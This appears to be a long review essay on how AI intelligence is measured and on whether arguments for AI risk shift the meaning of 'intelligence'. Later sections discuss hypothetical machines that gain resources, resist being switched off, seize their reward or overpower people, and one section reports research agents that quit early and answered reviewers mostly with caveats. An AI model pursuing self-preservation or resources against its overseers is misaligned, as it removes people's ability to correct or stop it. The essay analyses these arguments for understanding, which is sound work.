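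This results from adding up the scores, which lets a strength make up for any weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalises uneven profiles, and GPT-5 gets only 24 per cent on it. A harsher measure would multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. No theory of human intelligence can settle which of these is right, because people's abilities rise and fall together and psychologists rarely see someone with a perfect score in mathematics and no long-term memory.

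Planning counts for 1 per cent of the total. In the example question, someone has 14 days to visit three cities, stay a certain number of days in each and meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, using only two direct air routes. The solution is Reykjavik, then London, then Bucharest. GPT-5 got the mark. The question tests whether a system can find an order that meets the constraints, but not whether it can book the flights or change the plan if one is cancelled.

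*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that this one leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. So the brilliant adviser with no goals of its own could score 100 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate AGI from, for example, an AI that can acquire resources and defend its own existence, which they say could arrive before or after AGI.

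Hendrycks and colleagues depart even further from a goal-achievement definition in how they treat workarounds. Models often make up for poor long-term memory by keeping huge amounts of text in view, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Under a goal-achievement definition, a workaround counts if it works, as when the host uses his neighbour's oven. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the workarounds are inefficient and break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. This is a claim about performance, so a long enough test of goal achievement could check it.

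They thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. By August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

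### Rating the questions instead of the population

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the abilities each question demands instead of trying it out on people. They wrote 18 scoring guides for abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on their work, the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. A riddle might need level 3 in logical reasoning but only level 1 in science.

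A system's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If it usually solves problems at level 3 of logical reasoning and usually fails at level 4, its level is around 3.5. Unlike an IQ, this level wouldn't change if cleverer models were added to the sample. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings were better than the rival methods they tried at predicting whether a model would get a new question right, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

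At least for tasks that are questions, this deals with Bostrom's complaint that an AI's IQ wouldn't tell anyone what the machine could do. However, the scale is absolute only once everyone accepts the scoring guides and the model that applies them. Also, none of the 16 abilities that *Scales++* lists covers carrying out a plan or managing a budget. The method could probably add scales for these, but it would be harder to rate how much planning it takes to run a business for a year than how much logic it takes to solve a riddle.

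### Sampling programs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a definition of intelligence doesn't guarantee a way to measure it. Legg and Hutter's formula requires finding the shortest program for every computable environment, which nobody can do. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness avoided this problem by generating programs at random.

They used a programming language with only a handful of commands. A random generator writes a program one command at a time, and the program becomes an environment that the agent plays in for a fixed number of rounds. Any particular long program is much less likely to be generated than any particular short one, so simple environments appear more often. The average reward over many such programs estimates a weighted sum very similar to Legg and Hutter's. The tester doesn't have to calculate the complexity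 of an environment, because every program that produces it adds to its chance of appearing. Some programs run forever, so the tester stops any that take too long.

Legg and Veness tested several artificial agents this way. A random agent scored about zero, learning programs did better, and an approximation of AIXI did better still, which is the order the theory suggests. The choice of language still matters, for the same reason the choice of reference machine does.

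The method requires many environments. Suppose an agent's average reward varies between environments with a standard deviation of 50, on a scale from −100 to 100. A tester would need 10,000 environments to estimate the agent's overall average with a standard error of half a point. A computer can get through that many overnight, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours.

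### Twenty people and a learning program

A test for people therefore has to be much shorter. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes one built by a Spanish project. Javier Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues gave it to twenty people and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has tended to bring in each situation.

The player moves between a few connected cells. Two other characters, called Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern and leave rewards and penalties behind. A player who works out the pattern can follow Good and avoid Evil. The rewards and penalties balance out, so random play earns about zero on average. Each person played seven games, which grew from three cells and 20 moves to nine cells and 80 moves. People saw the cells and rewards on a screen, and the program received the same information as symbols.

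The twenty adults and the Q-learning program, which keeps a table, scored about the same. This was awkward, because Q-learning can't do most of what people can. Psychologists would have rejected an IQ test that produced such a result.

Several things may explain this result. Seven small games are a tiny sample, and a person could spend much of an early one working out what the display meant. The randomly generated games also involved little of what people are good at. They had no language or familiar objects, so people could hardly use the knowledge of the world that helps them nearly everywhere else. Good and Evil also followed a fixed route instead of reacting cleverly to the player.

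It is also possible that the test worked, since Legg and Hutter had suspected that people might not rank far above some learning algorithms. The scores would then be roughly right, and the surprise would come from the definition. A test of twenty people on seven games is too small to distinguish between these explanations. A longer test with harder games might be enough, if people pulled ahead as the games got harder. If people and the algorithm stayed level, the question would remain open, and supporters of the definition would have to explain why a measure of general intelligence misses most of the difference between a person and a table-based learning algorithm.

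### The C-test

In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test that combined the two traditions, called the C-test. It looks like part of an IQ test, but its difficulty levels come from the theory of computation. In one problem, the letters a, d, g, j are followed by m. In a harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x is followed by g, because two sequences alternate. One runs backwards through the alphabet from a (a, z, y, x), and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e, g).

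The difficulty of an item is the Kt of its rule, which is the length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time, so it can be worked out without first trying the item on a population. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) gives examples with difficulties of 9, 12 and 14. The easier of the two problems above has a difficulty of 9 and the harder one 12.

The C-test also deals with the objection that a series can have many answers, each of which fits some rule. Each item must be "unquestionable", meaning that no rule of similar length leads to a different answer. For example, Hernández-Orallo rejects the series a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is "one a, two b's, three c's", but d if it is "one a, then every letter twice", and the two rules are about equally simple.

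*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that people did worse on C-test items with higher Kt, and that those who did well on the test also tended to do well on ordinary IQ tests. This is good evidence that a measure of difficulty derived from theory can track what people find difficult. It doesn't make the test reliable for machines, because a machine could find the answers by searching through programs, as the test's designers do to find the shortest rule. Legg and Hutter regard the C-test as a universal test for passive environments, in which the agent predicts what comes next but can't affect it.

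The 2026 version, C-test ONE, uses language models as reference machines. One item begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order. To measure its difficulty, the test software looks for the hint with the fewest bits that lets a small language model continue the list. A hint has more bits when the small model, given the list, assigns its wording a lower probability. If a hint has 20 bits and the small model then uses 1,024 words and word fragments to reach the answer, the difficulty is 20 + log₂(1,024), or 30 bits.

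This allows a weak model to set questions that much stronger models can't answer, because checking a hint is far easier than thinking of one. The software generated 151 items, and 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on one modest graphics chip. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, which had to supply the next five terms without a mistake. Success fell steadily as the computed difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79 across all the models. For the ten models that are also in Epoch's index, ability correlated with the index at 0.76.

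A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability was about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 87. The hardest certified item was 380 bits, so the test could measure better models, though few items are that hard.

The choice of reference machine still changes the results. With Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by about 9 bits and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 19. With Phi-4, another small model, all three are within about a bit of one another. Some of this difference may be chance, since Phi-4 certified only 38 items. The weaker models also change order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is about 10 bits behind Claude Haiku 4.5 with Qwen3-14B but about 20 bits ahead with Phi-4.

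### Open-ended research

All of these tests give the agent feedback on how well it is doing or have a tester who knows the right answer. Much real work has neither. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI systems perform on tasks whose success is easy to verify and how they perform on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

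Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026). The experimenters gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers by AI researchers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the original papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

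The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions much like the human authors' but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both used less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding software, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

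The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found and, in dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A lack of feedback therefore can't fully explain their poor results. They needed to recognise that their approach had failed, think of a different one, and decide whether they had enough time and money left to try it. IQ batteries don't test this ability, and tests with random programs test it only on a small scale.

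Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days, so the experiment shows that these agents fell short of a high standard, but not how they compare with people under the same conditions. Most people, including many with high IQs, would fail to produce a publishable paper given that task and deadline. The models are also no longer the newest, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such evaluations regularly.

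Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar result on a task with a numerical score. They asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, although the agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The score made it easy to measure how well an idea worked, but the models still had to come up with the idea, so judging the result can't have been the only difficulty.

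Psychologists have a century of data linking people's test scores to their careers, but nothing comparable exists for machines. Giving models a few research projects can't establish how well a model's score on the C-test, the Wechsler scale or Epoch's index predicts its success at open-ended work. Researchers would have to test many models on many projects, and experts need days to grade each project.

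## Whether arguments about AI risk change the meaning of intelligence

Arguments about AI risk mostly depend on what a very intelligent machine could do and what goals it might have, rather than on test scores. They therefore depend on what "intelligent" means. Critics say that some of the best-known arguments use the word in one sense to show that the machine would be powerful, and in another to show that it might have terrible goals.

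### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, such as a risk of human extinction.

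The two philosophers think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control relies on Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". They call this general intelligence, meaning something like human intelligence but more of it. The orthogonality thesis relies on skill in choosing means to ends, which they call instrumental intelligence. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid even if both premises are true.

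Even if instrumental intelligence is compatible with any goal, general intelligence may not be, although it includes the instrumental kind. Similarly, a surgeon's steady hands are compatible with any attitude to her patients, but other qualities that make a good doctor may not be.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. They argue that a person raised to count grains of sand could think about that goal and drop it, so a machine that outperforms people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

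If both premises of the argument for AI risk are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo is far better than people at Go but knows nothing beyond the board. To threaten anyone, a game-playing machine would have to notice that it needs electricity, or that its opponent is a person it could bribe. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. A person can widen it further, for example by letting a small child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

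### Having a thought and acting on it

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A superintelligent machine could consider anything people can, including the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them. But intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the claim about promises is false for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go.

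If "better" instead means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine could correctly work out that killing everybody would break more of them and still do it, because it has no goal of obeying them.

This seems to answer the complaint about arbitrariness. The machine considers electricity because electricity affects whether it wins. It can understand the Ten Commandments equally well, but they matter to its plans only if someone else's belief in them affects whether it wins. Häggström concedes that the reply would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

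Cannon posted the paper on the forum LessWrong and asked for criticism. In the discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the paper's authors explained that they took the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent can't even consider certain moral claims. A participant replied that the thesis doesn't mean this, since agents can consider a claim without being moved by it. Bostrom's text supports the participant, because his thesis doesn't restrict what an agent can think about or what it can know about ethics. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes the same point by noting that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them.

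Another participant imagined a human in the machine's position. This person is in a simulation full of characters who feel nothing. Every real person, including the player's children, is a prisoner outside it, and they will all be tortured forever unless White wins one game of Go. The player would happily bribe Black to lose, and wouldn't care whether that was honourable. The example shows that someone can be ruthlessly single-minded without being stupid, but not that a pointless goal would survive reflection, because the player's goal is love for their children, which most people keep when they think about it.

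A third participant offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computing, as a superintelligent agent that never changes its goal. The authors answered that it can't reason about its goals at all, so it isn't an example of something that does so and keeps them. That's fair, but the example still counts against their second repair. AIXI-tl isn't confined to a board, because it considers hypotheses about a vast range of environments, so instrumental intelligence can be very broad in principle. (AIXI does have trouble representing itself as part of the world, which makes it a poor model of a machine that protects itself.)

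An agent also has a reason to keep its goal after thinking about it. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He allows exceptions: for instance, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.

People revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon say, but perhaps partly because they don't know what they want. They also don't all revise them in the same direction. One participant imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent but never change sides, because history, not logic, determined which country each prefers. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the disagreement can be pictured by treating an agent's reflection as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where such paths can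 end. According to the orthogonality thesis, they can end almost anywhere, while on the most optimistic moral view they all end in one place. There might also be a moderate number of endpoints, in which case developers would need to start the machine with goals near a good one.

Even if the optimistic view is right, humans might not be safe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom considers what would follow if maximising pleasure were the true morality. A machine that obeyed it might turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

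### Fodor's three meanings

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds three meanings of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks (page 22), a quantity on a single scale of cognitive power (pages 70 and 76), and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (page 107). He then judges how likely each step of Bostrom's argument is under each meaning.

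| Step | Human cognitive tasks | Single scale | Means-ends skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Skill at hacking, persuasion, research and so on | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every step likely, so Fodor concludes that Bostrom's argument works only by switching columns.

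The page references mostly support Fodor. Page 22 has the definition that Müller and Cannon quote, but it requires a machine to exceed human performance, not to think as humans do. Fodor counts pondering the meaning of life among the human cognitive tasks, and finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine good at all of them would want only paperclips. But a machine that wanted only paperclips could still write superb essays on the meaning of life if they led to more paperclips.

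The single scale is real too. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. "Optimization power" here means the effort that goes into improving it, which is another change of meaning, since Yudkowsky uses the term for a measure in bits. If the system supplies the effort itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. But MIRI quotes a note on page 273 in which Bostrom calls the single dimension inessential and says he offered the equations only as illustrations. Fodor also likens the scale to IQ, but the comparison is poor because Bostrom himself dismissed IQ as a guide to what an AI could do.

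Fast self-improvement doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Suppose a system has two abilities, programming and designing experiments, both at 100. Each month, each ability rises by a tenth of the other's level. Both then grow by 10 per cent a month and reach about 985 after two years. If experiment design stays at 100, programming still rises by 10 points a month, but reaches only 340. So the argument needs abilities that keep improving one another, and Fodor is right that we can't infer this from the word "intelligence". The philosopher David Chalmers, whom MIRI quotes, makes the argument without the word. Systems that program better than people could build systems that program better still, and if various reasoning abilities rise along with programming ability, those abilities will improve too. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) similarly recommends asking how hard it is to improve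 at each specific task involved.

Fodor's best point seems to be the one about hacking and persuasion. Bostrom's phrase is "means-ends reasoning in general", but a machine can reason well about means without knowing how a particular computer network or politician works. It has to learn those things, and how quickly it can do so depends on the data and access it has.

### Vinding on thinking and tools

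The writer Magnus Vinding objects to a different shift in the meaning of "intelligence", from thinking well to getting things done. His *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) answers the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. He argues that a clever person without arms or legs couldn't escape from a lion. He therefore wants writers to distinguish cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on hands, vocal cords, inherited culture and everything people have built.

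He doesn't think the line between intelligence and tools is sharp, because he regards cognitive abilities as tools too. He sees them as one part of the ability to achieve goals, and thinks people also need the other parts.

Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* applies this to self-improving AI. In an excerpt, *When Machines Improve Machines*, he borrows an example from Ramez Naam and calls the chip-maker Intel a "super goal achiever". Intel used its chips to design faster chips, yet its growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding expects that even if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, limited hardware and energy would soon hold them back. On this view, asking whether intelligence can grow explosively is much like asking whether the economy can.

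He is right that a brain achieves little alone, but this doesn't tell us how much a better brain would add. Dinner takes both a cook and an oven, and a better cook might greatly improve the meal or, if the oven is broken, make no difference. Intel is also weak evidence about machines that design machines, because faster chips didn't make its human engineers think faster.

### Whether a smarter machine could overpower people

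In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The book's description adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours could likewise depend on a superintelligence. The argument is that a machine smarter than us could overpower us.

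If "smarter" means "better at getting its way against human opposition", then a machine smarter than people could defeat them by definition, and the hard part is showing that anybody will build such a machine. MIRI accepts that the link between intelligence and power is trivial if "intelligence" means a kind of power. The link isn't trivial if intelligence is an average across environments, as in universal intelligence, because a machine could do better than people in most environments and still lose in the one where eight billion people are trying to switch it off.

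If "smarter" means "better at cognitive tasks", the inference also requires that the machine's advantage be in abilities that matter in a conflict, and that it be large enough to outweigh people's advantages, such as their numbers, weapons and control of the power supply.

The history of humans and other apes gives this premise only limited support. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) argues that the decisive differences were symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations. Acquiring these for the first time can happen only once, and humans have already done it. But a machine wouldn't need to repeat that step, because it could start with human language and technology. It would only have to use them better than people do.

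Vinding also uses chess to argue that there is less room above the best humans than people assume. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. That gap of about 700 points is much smaller than the one between a beginner and Carlsen, but it is still large enough that Carlsen would score under 2 per cent of the points against a perfect player and lose almost every game. However, chess gives both sides the same pieces, whereas people would begin a conflict with a new machine with most of the resources.

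MIRI relies more on speed. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, a far bigger advantage than Einstein had over anyone. MIRI grants that if a discovery required building a particle accelerator first, the building work might matter more than the thinking. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes an argument by Lawrence that uncertainty accumulates so quickly in some forecasts that more computing soon stops helping. A fast planner might avoid this problem by reacting to events as they happen, but it would then depend on being able to act.

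The premise is plausible if the machine has a big enough advantage in the right abilities, but it doesn't follow simply from the machine being smarter. It also depends on who "us" refers to, because outthinking any one person is much easier than outthinking a civilisation that has capable machines of its own.

### Whether a cleverer machine would behave better

A more comforting inference is that a cleverer machine would behave better, because cleverer people tend to. Even if this is true of people, there are several possible reasons for it, and they have different implications for machines.

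Clever people might behave well because they foresee getting caught. A machine with the same foresight would behave well for as long as people could catch and punish it, but it might become too powerful for that. Clever people might also have had better schooling and safer childhoods, which have no obvious equivalent in a machine. Or most people might care about others to begin with, and clever people might be better at acting on it. The same ability can serve harmful aims, since remembering which guest is allergic to nuts helps a poisoner as well as a kind host.

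A link between cleverness and good behaviour in people would extend to any clever machine only if clear thinking itself produces good motives. That requires moral truths that compel anyone who understands them to act well. Otherwise, the inference from people to machines must assume that whatever creates the link in people is also present in the machine.

If the link comes from evolution, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests, a machine without that history may lack it. Bostrom says a machine copied from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Systems that learn from human writing fall between these two cases. They learn much of what people know about kindness, but researchers would need to study them to find out how far they also acquire the motive to be kind.

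The opposite inference, that a cleverer machine would behave worse, also needs an extra premise, such as Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals, like staying in existence and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. An agent that understands this better is more likely to pursue those intermediate goals. Whether people get hurt depends on what else the agent wants and what it can do without being stopped or punished.

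### Using one term throughout

A simple test for a shift in meaning is to replace "intelligence" everywhere with one defined term and see whether the argument still works.

The argument for AI risk fails if "intelligence" means psychometric ability, because a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do anything except answer that kind of question.

Universal intelligence, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis, because a top score isn't compatible with every final goal. An agent gets a high score by collecting whatever reward each environment offers. An agent that wanted only paperclips would score badly, because it would ignore most rewards except where collecting them led to paperclips. A system that is extremely good at earning rewards could still do great harm if its makers reward the wrong thing, or if it can seize control of the reward.

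If intelligence means optimization power, an intelligent system can have any goal, because the measure uses the agent's own ranking of outcomes. If a system reliably achieves outcomes that people are trying hard to prevent, they have by definition failed to control it. But because optimization power measures success, nearly all of the dispute is then about whether somebody will build such a system.

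Instrumental rationality works best, as long as it covers many domains:

1. Developers may build a machine with far more skill than people at prediction, planning and choosing means in nearly every domain, including engineering and dealing with people.
2. That skill is compatible with a very wide range of final goals.
3. For many of those goals, it would help the machine to take resources from people and prevent them from switching it off.
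4. With the means available to it, the machine might succeed.
5. So building it carries a risk of catastrophe.

This version doesn't use the word "intelligence" and refers to the same skill throughout, so Müller and Cannon's charge of invalidity doesn't apply. The fourth line is the extra premise about power, which was implicit in the original argument's phrase "out of human control". It also uses "might" where Müller and Cannon's version used "would". In the LessWrong discussion, a participant objected that few people who worry about AI think losing control is certain, and one of the authors accepted that the argument perhaps doesn't require certainty.

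The weaker wording makes the argument easier to defend, but it also proves less. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a different switch, from the claim that a superintelligence could have hostile goals to the claim that it probably would. Bostrom's arguments support only the possibility. A possible outcome can still be very unlikely, such as shuffling a pack of cards into perfect order. Estimating the probability requires evidence about how developers train real systems and what goals those systems end up with.

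Häggström accepts that the argument doesn't provide a number for the risk. Uncertainty about moral truth lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, but he bases that on much more than these premises. John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, has some sympathy for the view that moral beliefs motivate. But in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, he recommends proceeding for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, since it may be and the stakes are high.

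Some arguments for concern about AI don't depend on superintelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up. The definition of intelligence matters little for accumulative risks, because systems that are good at a few things and bad at others can also cause harm.
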